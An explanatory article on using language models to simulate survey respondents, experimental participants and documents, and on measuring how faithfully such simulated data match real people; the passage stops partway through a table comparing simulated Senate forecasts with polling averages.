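# Simulating people and documents with language models: how faithful is the data?

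## How is data made with simulated people and templates?

Simulated data are answers, conversations, documents or records that come from a computer program rather than from the people or organisations that would normally supply them. Since about 2023 the program has often been a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks it a survey question and records the reply as a respondent's answer. Other researchers have models play experimental participants or customers writing to a help desk, or generate the emails and invoices of a fictional company. Survey researchers use the terms silicon samples, synthetic respondents and simulated responses, while computer scientists use user simulation and synthetic data.

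### Synthetic populations

Synthetic populations are older than language models. Census offices publish tables for small areas, such as the number of households of each size in a neighbourhood, but for privacy they release complete household records only as a sample from a much larger area. Planners who wanted to model traffic household by household needed complete records for every neighbourhood. Beckman, Baggerly and McKay (1996), in *Creating synthetic baseline populations*, built them by combining summary tables from the 1990 US census with a public sample of real records.

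Their method is based on iterative proportional fitting, which *Generating Synthetic Population* (2022), a paper on simulating India's population, credits to Deming and Stephan (1940). Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 households. The census tables give its marginal distributions, the totals for each characteristic taken alone: 40 one-person households and 60 larger ones, and 40 households without a car and 60 with one. The tables don't show how many one-person households have no car, so a regional sample of 100 records supplies a first guess. The procedure scales that guess to match the household-size totals, then the car-ownership totals, and repeats until both match.

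| | One person, no car | One person, car | Larger, no car | Larger, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional sample | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| After scaling to household size | 16 | 24 | 12 | 48 |
| After scaling to car ownership | 22.9 | 20.0 | 17.1 | 40.0 |
| Final table | 21.6 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 41.6 |

The scaling changes the totals but preserves the sample's association between the two characteristics. In both the first and last rows, the odds of having no car are about 2.7 times as high for one-person households as for larger ones. In a second step, which *SPEW* (2017) describes for populations around the world, a program draws real records from the sample, using the proportions in the final table as weights. Each record includes other details, such as income and ages, so the result is a full list of plausible residents. Modellers of traffic and infectious disease start their simulations from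 such lists. The method requires a sample of real records that contains the variables of interest, and often no such sample exists.

### Language models and prompts

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the passage, and repeats the process. Developers begin with pre-training, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum posts well. The result is a base model, which continues documents. For example, given the top half of a completed questionnaire, it will produce a plausible lower half.

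Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well requires a model of the people in it. One of their examples is a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. A sensible continuation depends on what each of them wants and knows. Predicting the next post in a forum argument likewise depends on what the posters want and know. Pre-training therefore leaves a base model able to write as a wide range of characters.

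Few people use base models directly. In post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, and reinforce helpful and accurate replies. The resulting chatbot answers a question, where a base model might follow it with more questions. Marks and colleagues regard the assistant as one more character the model simulates, refined by post-training. They find this view useful but are unsure how complete it is. If they are right, a researcher who asks a chatbot to answer as a 58-year-old bus driver is asking for a different character from the one its developers refined.

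A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. Researchers often divide it into a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and a user prompt, which holds the current task. A few-shot prompt includes worked examples, while a zero-shot prompt has none. The main alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised set of examples. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies both methods to two large American surveys, the General Social Survey and the National Health Interview Survey. The few-shot prompt for each question included the profiles and real answers of 20 past respondents for the General Social Survey and 15 for the health survey. Fine-tuning used the same kind of profile-and-answer pairs to change the model's parameters, so the pairs did not have to appear in the prompt.

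Temperature, another setting that affects simulated answers, controls how much chance enters when the program picks a token. Suppose the model gives "agree" a probability of 60%, "neither" 30% and "disagree" 10%. At temperature $T$, the program draws each answer in proportion to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its original probability. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they flatten to 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature falls to zero, the program picks the most likely answer every time, so a hundred simulated respondents with the same profile would all answer "agree".

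Studies differ in how they choose among a model's possible answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes always taking the most likely answer as a common strategy. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* sets the temperature at 0.6 to allow some variation. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tests a range of settings on the grounds that no natural value guarantees the best results.

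### Simulated people

The simplest simulated person is a demographic persona, which a researcher creates by putting a few facts about someone in the prompt. For example, the researcher might describe a 58-year-old bus driver in Leeds who left school at 16 and rents a flat, then ask whether the government should spend more, less or the same on public transport, and instruct the model to reply with one of those three options. If the model replies "more", a program converts the word to the survey's numerical code and records it in one cell of a data table. In an experiment, the researcher would also describe the condition to which the bus driver had been assigned.

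*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compares three instructions for simulating respondents to the International Social Survey Programme, which runs in many countries. The first asks the model to immerse itself fully in the respondent's role. The second is a brief instruction to "answer as a real person with these traits". The third asks the model to predict the respondent's most likely answer as an analyst, instead of playing a role.

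Repeating the exercise with personas that match a real population produces a silicon sample, a term that Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced in 2023. The personas may copy the demographics of real survey respondents or come from a ready-made collection such as Nemotron-Personas, which the chipmaker NVIDIA publishes and whose Singapore edition follows that country's real distributions. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "synthetic responses" because the method is an attempt to estimate what a specified set of respondents would say, without sampling anyone.

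A researcher can also let the model invent the personas. Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026), in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, gave two models 14 questions and their answer codes from a US health survey and asked for records representative of adults in Colorado or Mississippi. The models made up each respondent's age, income, race, smoking habits and insurance. Each request produced 75 records, because larger batches came back cut off or garbled, and a program discarded any record with an impossible code. The team collected 6,220 records for Colorado and 3,044 for Mississippi, then used them in iterative proportional fitting in place of the usual real sample. This produced synthetic populations of 4.4 million adults in Colorado and 2.2 million in Mississippi, with a home census tract for each adult.

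A digital twin, by contrast, stands for one identified participant. For example, a woman might have answered 200 questions last spring, saying that she pays off her credit card every month, distrusts insurers and has kept the same bank since she was 19. The prompt contains all 200 answers and then a question she has never seen: would she move her savings for an extra half a percent of interest? Because she is real, a researcher can also ask her. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) cites Twin-2K-500, a public data set for this purpose, which holds the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions.

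Simulated people can be built from interviews instead of questionnaires. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter report that Gallup and the AI firm Simile have interviewed about 1,000 members of Gallup's American panel in depth since autumn 2025 and built an agent from each interview. Gallup calls a collection of such agents an agent bank, and puts a new question to the whole bank at once.

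A generative agent can keep acting over time because software around the model stores a memory for it, whereas a persona or twin only answers a question. For example, suppose a simulated baker's memory includes a note that the neighbour complained about noise at five in the morning. When the neighbour's agent enters the shop, the software finds the note and adds it to the prompt, and the model writes an apology. The software then records the conversation in both agents' memories, and this record may affect what they do next week.

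In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) designed the architecture that gave these systems their name and tried it on 25 characters in a small game town. The system records each character's experiences in a memory stream, a running list in plain English. The list soon becomes too long to fit in any prompt, so a retrieval step picks out entries that are recent, important and relevant to the moment. From time to time the model also writes reflections, which are general conclusions from many memories, and plans, which it starts as an outline of the day and then breaks into smaller actions. The system adds both to the memory stream for later retrieval.

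The simulated customer is a narrower role. A tester gives a model a situation and a goal. For example, the model might play a customer whose kettle, ordered on 3 May, arrived cracked. The customer wants a refund, will refuse a replacement, and gives the order number only when asked. The model exchanges messages with a shop's AI support system until the matter is settled or they reach a message limit. The tester then checks the shop's test database to see whether the refund went through. Models can play other roles in the same way. *PICon* (2026) lists doctor–patient simulation and commercial synthetic-user testing among current applications, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) covers simulated students for teachers to tutor.

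### Templates and rule-driven engines

Generating documents or records may not require a language model. A template is a fixed pattern with slots, such as "Dear NAME, your appointment on DATE at CLINIC has moved to NEW DATE." A program fills the slots from lists and can produce a million such letters. Because it fills each slot, the program can also label exactly which words are the old date and which are the new in every letter. A system that learns to read letters needs these labels, which people would otherwise have to write by hand.

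The answer key can include answers that don't appear in any of the template's slots. In *Chinese-Jev* (2026), a program invents three to six holiday lodgings or restaurants with prices, distances and services, prints them in a Chinese template with some selection conditions, and computes how many meet those conditions. It marks some of the facts as unknown, then keeps a counting question only if the count is still certain.

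*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) uses a similar method for Portuguese legal messages. A program chooses a specification at random, applies fixed rules to derive the correct label for every question, and assembles the text from stored openings, bodies and closings. The training and test texts have no stored phrases in common, so memorising the training wording would not help a system on the test.

A language model can also fill the slots or write the whole text from a prompt. *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature* (2026) uses prompt templates that specify a field, such as health or agriculture, and a type of reference to a data set (named, descriptive or vague). The model then writes a matching passage. This makes the wording far more varied but the label less reliable, because the label records what the prompt specified and the model may have written something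 else.

In a rule-driven engine, a program decides the facts and a language model writes the text. For example, the program might decide that a web server failed at 14:10 on Tuesday, that Priya was on call and that she fixed it at 15:35. It would then pass those facts to the model three times, for Priya's chat message, the incident report and the apology to a client. If the model made up the facts for each document itself, it could easily give three different times. *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) simulates an entire company this way.

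### Reasons and uses

The most obvious reason to simulate survey respondents is to save money. Fewer people respond to surveys than used to, so pollsters have to contact more people. An article in The Conway Daily Sun reports that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Simulated answers cost far less and arrive almost immediately.

Simulation could provide data that is hard or impossible to collect from people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, collect proposals to simulate elites and small minorities, who are difficult to recruit, and people of the past, who can't be interviewed. Simulated respondents don't tire, so a questionnaire can be as long as the researcher likes. Researchers could also simulate studies that no ethics board would allow on people, such as riskier versions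 of the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners.

Privacy and scarcity are the usual obstacles to collecting real documents. *Beyond Human Annotation* (Ying, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers generate document data, notes that labelling by hand is slow, often needs experts, and cannot cover rare or confidential material. A company that wants software to read a new type of invoice may not have any examples yet. Real collections of business documents exist, but Flynt points to the legal limits on sharing them.

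Researchers use much of the output, including the legal messages and the lodging tables, to train other models. Some of it is used to test software. The cracked kettle example tests the shop's support system, and designers collect simulated feedback on an interface before any real user sees it.

Survey researchers use simulated respondents to pilot questionnaires. Rothschild and colleagues describe running a draft questionnaire through a model many times to find ambiguous wording or a branch that leads nowhere. Hullman and colleagues describe an equivalent for experiments, which they call "simulate-then-validate", where researchers simulate many possible studies and then run the most promising one on people.

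Estimation requires better data, because the simulated answers become part of the result. Researchers may use them to fill gaps in a human survey, such as a subgroup with too few respondents, and some vendors sell data sets with no human respondents. In statistical calibration, researchers use a smaller sample of real answers to correct an estimate made from simulated answers to the same questions. Gallup has ruled out simulated responses for its published population estimates. Marlar and Ritter hope to use them for pretesting questions and exploring the views of hard-to-reach groups.

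## What would count as a faithful simulation?

Fidelity is how closely simulated data match the data they stand for, and this match can be measured in several ways. A simulated survey might reproduce the share of people giving each answer, how widely their answers spread, how answers to different questions are related, or what each respondent said. A simulated experiment might reproduce the effect of a treatment. Some researchers also count a simulation as successful when readers can't tell its text from real text. A simulation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a claim of accuracy means little without a specified measure.

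### Shares and spread

Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether their town is a good place to grow old, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their answers split evenly, but in a simulation of the same people, 80 of them answer 3.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3 | 1.41 |
| Simulation | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 3 | 0.45 |

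The real town is divided and the simulated one is lukewarm, but their means are the same, so comparing only means would miss the difference. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, reveals it. The ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the human one is 0.32. A ratio below 1 indicates variance compression (the simulated answers spread too little), and a ratio above 1 means that they spread too widely.

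Total variation distance compares the whole distribution. It is the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, and it equals half the sum of the differences between the shares:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2+0.1+0.6+0.1+0.2)=0.6$$

Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, accounts for how far each answer has to move. To match the real town, 30 of the 100 simulated answers must move from 3 to 2, and 20 must move from 2 to 1. On the other side, 30 must move from 3 to 4, and 20 from 4 to 5. That makes 100 steps for 100 people, an average of 1.0 step each.

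The two distances can rank errors differently. If a simulation moved everyone who answered 1 to 2, both distances would be 0.2. If it moved them all to 5, the total variation distance would still be 0.2, but the earth mover's distance would be 0.8. Earth mover's distance therefore suits ordered scales, while total variation distance also works for answers with no order, such as party names.

### Individual answers

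When each simulated respondent stands for a real one, researchers can compare them in pairs. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, define individual accuracy as

$$1-\frac{\text{mean absolute error}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

The absolute error is the gap between the person's answer and the simulated one, ignoring its sign. If a simulation of the divided town predicts 3 for everyone, it is off by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 steps for the five groups, an average of 1.2. The scale spans four steps, so the accuracy is 1 − 1.2/4, or 70%, even though the prediction contains no information about anyone.

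A high correlation across people is harder to achieve this way. Correlation measures whether the people who gave higher answers also received higher predictions, from −1 (the reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect straight-line relation). Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might predict 3 for both, while digital twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so accuracy is the same, but only the twins' predictions show which person feels less in control.

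Some studies instead compute the correlation across questions within each person. This usually gives a higher figure, because people answer some questions alike. For example, nearly everyone agrees that children should learn to read, and few people want their taxes doubled. A simulation that gave every person the average answer to each question would therefore score well on this measure, even though it could not distinguish one person from another.

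The next table applies these measures to four simulations of the divided town.

| Simulated answers | Earth mover's distance | Ratio of standard deviations | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for everyone | 1.2 | 0 | 70% | Undefined |
| 0/10/80/10/0, assigned at random | 1.0 | 0.32 | 69% | 0 |
| The real shares, assigned at random | 0 | 1 | 60% | 0 |
| Correct, except that 1 becomes 2 and 5 becomes 4 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 90% | 0.95 |

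The simulation with perfect shares has the lowest accuracy. When there is no way to predict how one person's answer will differ from another's, guessing the middle for everyone is safer than spreading the guesses out. In the bottom row, both individual scores are excellent, but the simulation leaves out the 40% of people who hold a strong view.

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, explain the conflict with the law of total variance:

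$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid X])+E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)]$$

Here $Y$ is the answer and $X$ is everything in the respondent's profile. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is $E[Y\mid X]$, the average answer among people with that profile. Such predictions have the variance in the first term but not the second, which is the disagreement among people with identical profiles. On a European survey about artificial intelligence, the best individual predictions came from conventional statistical models trained on real answers, and the standard deviations of those predictions were only about half those of the human answers. Variance compression therefore doesn't prove that a language model has failed, but it does make the output unsuitable for studying how far people disagree.

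### Relations and treatment effects

Most social research concerns relations between variables, such as whether older people trust banks more or whether people who like their work also do it better. Structural fidelity means that the simulated data match the real data on these relations. A simulation can get the share of people giving each answer right and still lack it. For example, if a program drew each of a simulated respondent's answers separately from the real shares for that question, every question would look right on its own, but the same respondent could say they love their job in one answer and hate it in the next.

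A simulation can also get the overall level of opinion wrong but capture some of the pattern across groups, as all four language models did in the European survey. They made views about workplace uses of AI too negative, by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a four-point scale. Yet the real and simulated averages for different age groups had correlations of at least 0.82, although a high correlation is easy to reach with so few groups.

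Researchers can compare correlations or regression coefficients between simulated and human data. A regression coefficient estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while holding others fixed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) separately check how often the simulated coefficient has the right sign and whether its size is right. They also use the concordance correlation coefficient, which equals 1 only if the simulated values match the human ones exactly. An ordinary correlation would also equal 1 if every simulated coefficient were twice the human one.

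Small individual errors can still produce a wrong coefficient. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a regression of donations on political affiliation. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and a model predicts $2 too much for every Democrat and $2 too little for every Republican. The errors average zero, but the estimated gap between the parties is off by $4. Hullman and colleagues also cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

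A treatment effect is also a relation, between the condition a participant was in and the answer they gave. The loosest test is whether the simulated effect has the right direction and is statistically significant. A stricter test compares the sizes of the real and simulated effects, often using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Variance compression inflates $d$. If a leaflet about local services raised the average answer by 0.3 points in both the real and the simulated town, $d$ would be 0.21 for the people and 0.67 for the simulation. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly proportional to $1/d^2$, so a researcher who used the simulated $d$ to plan a study would recruit about a tenth of the people required.

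Simulated effects can also be in the right order across experiments but much too large. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports this in all its simulations of five experiments. The correct order might be enough to choose which experiment to run first, but the sizes would not show how much each treatment matters.

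### Floors and benchmarks

Predicting 3 every time scores 70%, so a simulation's score should be compared with a floor, the score that a predictor with little or no information would get. Random guessing in the divided town would score 60%. In Peng and colleagues' data, random answers scored 63% and a language model told nothing about the person scored 73%. A model given hundreds of that person's earlier answers scored 75%, only 2 points above the model told nothing and 12 above random answers.

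Random guessing is usually too low a baseline. In Park and colleagues' test on 150 General Social Survey questions, random guessing exactly matched 35% of people's answers, while giving everyone the most common answer to each question matched 59.3%. Personas built from demographics matched 60.4%, so they captured almost nothing about individuals beyond the most common answers.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, used a demographic lookup table as a further minimum baseline. They built it from half the real respondents by finding the most common answer for each demographic profile, then scored it on the other half. They argue that accuracy figures for language models can't be interpreted without baselines of this kind. The comparison favours the table, because it uses real answers to the question being tested, which a researcher simulating a new question doesn't have.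 A model that loses to the table may still be useful for new questions, but the loss shows that simulating the individual added no accuracy beyond what demographics alone provide.

A score also needs a benchmark for good performance. People don't always give the same answer twice, so nobody should expect a simulation to match them every time. The usual benchmark is test-retest consistency. When Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again two weeks later, 79.5% of the answers matched.

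Researchers often report a simulation's accuracy as a share of human retest consistency. The demographic personas score 76% on this measure (60.4 divided by 79.5), but predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75%, and random guessing scores 44%. It is more informative to measure how far a simulation improves on the most common answer, as a share of the improvement needed to match the retest. The personas gained 1.1 of the 20.2 points needed, or about 5%.

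The ratio also depends on how long the researchers wait before asking participants the same questions again. On 108 of 131 shared questions, Park and colleagues' participants were more consistent over two weeks than earlier panels had been over years. A longer wait would usually lower the benchmark and so raise every simulation's ratio, even if its predictions stayed the same.

A simulation can also score above the benchmark set by the consistency of a person's own answers. If someone answers "agree" 80% of the time and "disagree" otherwise, depending on mood, two of their answers will match 68% of the time. A simulation that always answers "agree" will be right 80% of the time.

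Comparisons of distributions also need benchmarks, because two samples of real people differ by chance. A random sample of 100 people from an evenly split population would typically have a total variation distance of about 0.08 from that population. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared simulated employees with 263 real ones in Lithuania, using a combined score for answer shares, correlations and other properties. The real answers of 100 of those employees scored 0.89 rather than 1. The paper's most demanding minimum benchmark was a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces the answer shares for each question and the correlations between questions without a language model. It scored 0.82 when fitted to the other 163 employees, and the best of 37 language models scored 0.81.

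### Believability to readers

Some researchers show people a mixture of real and simulated responses, ask which is which, and treat failure to tell them apart as evidence that the simulation is valid. Hullman and colleagues describe several such studies. This failure is some evidence that the simulation matches people's writing style. If careful readers can't find a difference, the simulated text probably lacks the obvious signs of a machine, such as stilted politeness, and that may be all a game designer wants.

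The argument is weak for survey data, because a judge who reads one response at a time can't see how the responses are distributed. In the simulated town, an answer of 3 is believable from any resident. The mistake is that 80 of 100 residents give it. To notice this, a judge would have to see many answers together and know the real shares.

A more sensitive test can detect differences that a less sensitive one misses. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a simple classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, to separate simulated employees from real ones. It separated every model's sample from the humans, with a median AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen simulated respondent as more likely to be simulated than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The two kinds of data are therefore not interchangeable, but some analyses of the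 simulated data could still be sound, since the classifier might be relying on a difference that doesn't matter to the researcher's question.

People can even rate a simulation as more believable than human role-players. Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* describes a test of the generative agents in the 2023 game town. Crowdworkers watched a replay of one character's life and answered interview questions as that character. Another 100 crowdworkers ranked the answers for believability and placed the full agent system's answers well above the role-players'. The characters were fictional, so there were no real person's answers to compare against. The ranking shows that the agents were convincing, but not whether real townspeople would behave as they did.

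Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed simulations with interacting agents and found that studies often rely on face validity, meaning that the behaviour looks right to an observer. One danger is that a model trained on the scientific literature may reproduce a social pattern from published findings, and the researcher may wrongly believe that the pattern arose from the agents' interactions.

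### Validation by intended use

To compare ways of simulating a survey from a small pilot sample, Choi and colleagues divide fidelity into three kinds. Marginal fidelity means that the simulated answers match the distribution of the real ones, including its spread. Structural fidelity means that the relations between variables match, and treatment effects fit here too. Individual fidelity means that each simulated respondent matches their real counterpart. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues make nearly the same division, using the terms distributional, substantive and predictive validity, and argue that researchers should choose which kind to test based on the intended use.

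Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė likewise point out that different uses make different demands. Putting the two accounts together gives a rough guide:

| Intended use | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Estimating how many people hold a view | Shares of each answer |
| Studying how far people disagree | Spread and shape of the distribution |
| Comparing social groups | Differences between the groups |
| Piloting an experiment | Direction of the effect |
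| Choosing an experiment's sample size | Size of the effect and spread of the answers |
| Filling in a respondent's missing answer | That person's answer |
| Replacing a human sample for any analysis | All of the above |

The European survey shows that the best simulation can depend on its use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest individual errors of the four language models. On general attitudes to AI, however, its answers had only 54% of the human standard deviation, compared with 85% for GPT-4.1 mini, which also came closer to the real distribution. A researcher filling in missing answers would prefer Claude, while one studying the range of opinion would prefer GPT-4.1 mini, and neither could choose between them from a single overall score.

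A combined score such as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's makes it easy to rank 37 models, but the ranking depends on the weights. They gave 25% each to distributions and correlations, and 10% to differences between demographic groups. Someone studying only demographic groups would want different weights. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues reject a universal score for this reason, and because a good result on one property can hide a bad one on another. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also report the components separately.

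If researchers judge a simulation by its intended use, they can make almost any simulation look valid by trying several measures and then naming the use that suits the best result. Fixing the use, the measure and the required score before generating any data would prevent this. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fixed their measures and weights before sending any requests to a language model.

Even an honest test's results may not hold for anything the researcher didn't test. In the European survey, the models received the same profiles for every question but did much better on general attitudes to AI than on its use at work, so a good result on the attitude questions would not have justified trusting the answers about work.

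## Do simulated respondents reproduce a population's answers?

Researchers first tested silicon samples on voting. Argyle and colleagues (2023) wrote short descriptions of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters, and had the language model GPT-3 predict each person's vote. The predictions matched the real votes 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026).

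A model has what Argyle and colleagues called algorithmic fidelity if the relations it has learned between people's circumstances, ideas and attitudes match those in the human population. This property would justify using the model to simulate respondents. Given a description of an elderly Baptist farmer, such a model should produce the range of answers that elderly Baptist farmers give, even to questions that no survey has asked them.

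A 90% match on votes is weak evidence for such a broad property. The descriptions included party and ideology, and most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate. If 93% of Democrats and Republicans do so, a rule based only on party will predict 93% of their votes correctly. Predicting opinions that depend less on party is a harder test.

### Feelings about social groups

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) tested simulated respondents on feeling thermometers, which ask people to rate a group, such as Muslims or conservatives, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo descriptions of 7,530 real respondents from the 2016 and 2020 election studies, including each person's party and ideology. They simulated each person 30 times and collected ratings of 16 groups, for a total of about 3.6 million.

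Every simulated average was within one human standard deviation of the real one, and the simulated ratings ranked the groups in nearly the same order, from most to least liked. One standard deviation is a lenient test. If real ratings of a group averaged 65 with a standard deviation of 25, a simulated average of 45 would pass.

The spread of the ratings was less accurate, with simulated ratings varying less than human ones, especially for racial and religious groups. Simulated Democrats also liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were similarly extreme. These errors were 10 to 20 points on the thermometer and made the simulated population more hostile than the real one.

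The answers can be both too narrow and too polarised because they vary too little within each party and differ too much between parties. These two errors can cancel out in the overall figures. Suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and they rate liberals as follows.

| | Democrats' mean | Republicans' mean | Standard deviation within each party | Overall mean | Overall standard deviation |
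|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65 | 35 | 22 | 50 | 26.6 |
| Simulation | 75 | 25 | 8 | 50 | 26.2 |

The simulation exaggerates the gap between the parties by two-thirds and removes most of the disagreement within them. Someone who checked only the last two columns would miss both errors and conclude that the simulation was nearly perfect.

Planning a study from simulated data could lead a researcher to interview too few people. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a study would need for a 99% chance of detecting that the parties' dislike of each other had grown since 2012. The simulated data implied that 33 would be enough. The human data imply roughly 300, because the change was smaller and the standard deviation about twice as large.

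They also ran the kind of regression that political scientists use to study which people feel warmly towards which groups. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those (about 15% of all the coefficients) had the opposite sign. The coefficients for ideology were the most accurate, and those for party had the right sign but were too large. Those for age, income and the other demographic variables were much less accurate. A researcher using the simulated data to study whether richer people feel warmer towards immigrants could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion from the one the human data support.

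The last problem was repeatability. The researchers ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023, changing nothing themselves. OpenAI updated the model between the June and July runs, and the researchers couldn't tell what had changed in it. The June ratings were close to April's, but in July the coldest ratings were noticeably warmer and the warmest were a little cooler.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about current models. But the test was easy, because the survey is famous and American, and both waves took place before the model's training data ended. When the researchers repeated the test with other questions and in other countries, the results were often worse.

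### Twenty data sets and 45 models

Single studies like these are hard to compare, because each has its own questions, model and measure. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) puts 20 data sets into one format and tests 45 models on them. The data sets cover more than 130 countries and include opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes. One part has 7,167 questions about broad populations, and another has 6,343 about groups that share a particular characteristic, such as people aged 30 to 49.

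SimBench tests whether a model can predict the distribution of a group's answers without simulating individuals. The prompt describes the group and gives a multiple-choice question, and a chatbot estimates what percentage of the group would choose each option. For base models, the researchers read the probabilities of the answer options directly. A good score therefore doesn't show that a silicon sample, which simulates one persona at a time, would reproduce the distribution.

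The score is based on total variation distance (TVD):

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(\text{people},\text{model})}{\mathrm{TVD}(\text{people},\text{uniform})}\right)$$

"Uniform" is a guess that spreads answers evenly over the options. It scores 0, and a perfect prediction scores 100. Suppose 60% of people want a new library, 30% don't and 10% are unsure. The uniform guess is 0.27 away from the real answers. A prediction of 50%, 35% and 15% is 0.10 away and scores 62.5. A prediction that everyone wants the library is 0.40 away and scores −50, even though it identifies the most popular answer. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole data set, because its distance on a single question can be zero.

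The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. This means it removed about 40% of the error of a uniform guess, which uses no information about people. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 34.5, most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than the uniform guess.

The overall score hides large differences between kinds of question, as a selection of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results shows.

| Data set | What people did | Score |
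|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Gave opinions in American surveys | 67.2 |
| WisdomOfCrowds | Answered factual questions | 56.8 |
| Afrobarometer | Gave opinions in African surveys | 47.8 |
| European Social Survey | Gave opinions in European surveys | 44.5 |
| Latinobarómetro | Gave opinions in Latin American surveys | 19.6 |
| Choices13k | Chose between gambles | 5.5 |
| OSPsychMACH | Rated themselves on Machiavellianism | −9.2 |
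| Jester | Rated jokes | −19.2 |
| MoralMachine | Chose an outcome in a moral dilemma | −38.2 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models are better at predicting stated opinions than choices. Much of the table fits that conclusion, but the same model scored 70.7 on a companion set of classic moral dilemmas, so having to predict a choice can't be the only difficulty. Scores also differ widely between American and Latin American opinions, even though the two data sets are of the same general kind.

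Current models would probably score higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Larger models did better within each family, and across eight models the score had a correlation of 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. But having a model reason at length before answering didn't help. Claude's score fell slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5, when it had a reasoning budget.

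Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, which pollsters seldom need help with, and lowered scores on questions where people disagreed most.

### The 2026 Senate elections

When a model is tested on old surveys, its training data may have included the results. A forecast made before an election avoids this problem because the outcome isn't known yet. Verasight ran such a test on 14 competitive US Senate races in the 2026 midterms.

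Verasight began with a post-stratification frame, a table of how many people have each combination of characteristics. It adjusted the table's 21 million cells to match the 2024 election results and current figures for party identification. It then drew 1,000 personas per state from the frame and had GPT-6 Sol, a current OpenAI model, estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. Verasight fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with polling averages from the same day.

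| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Remaining error without that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

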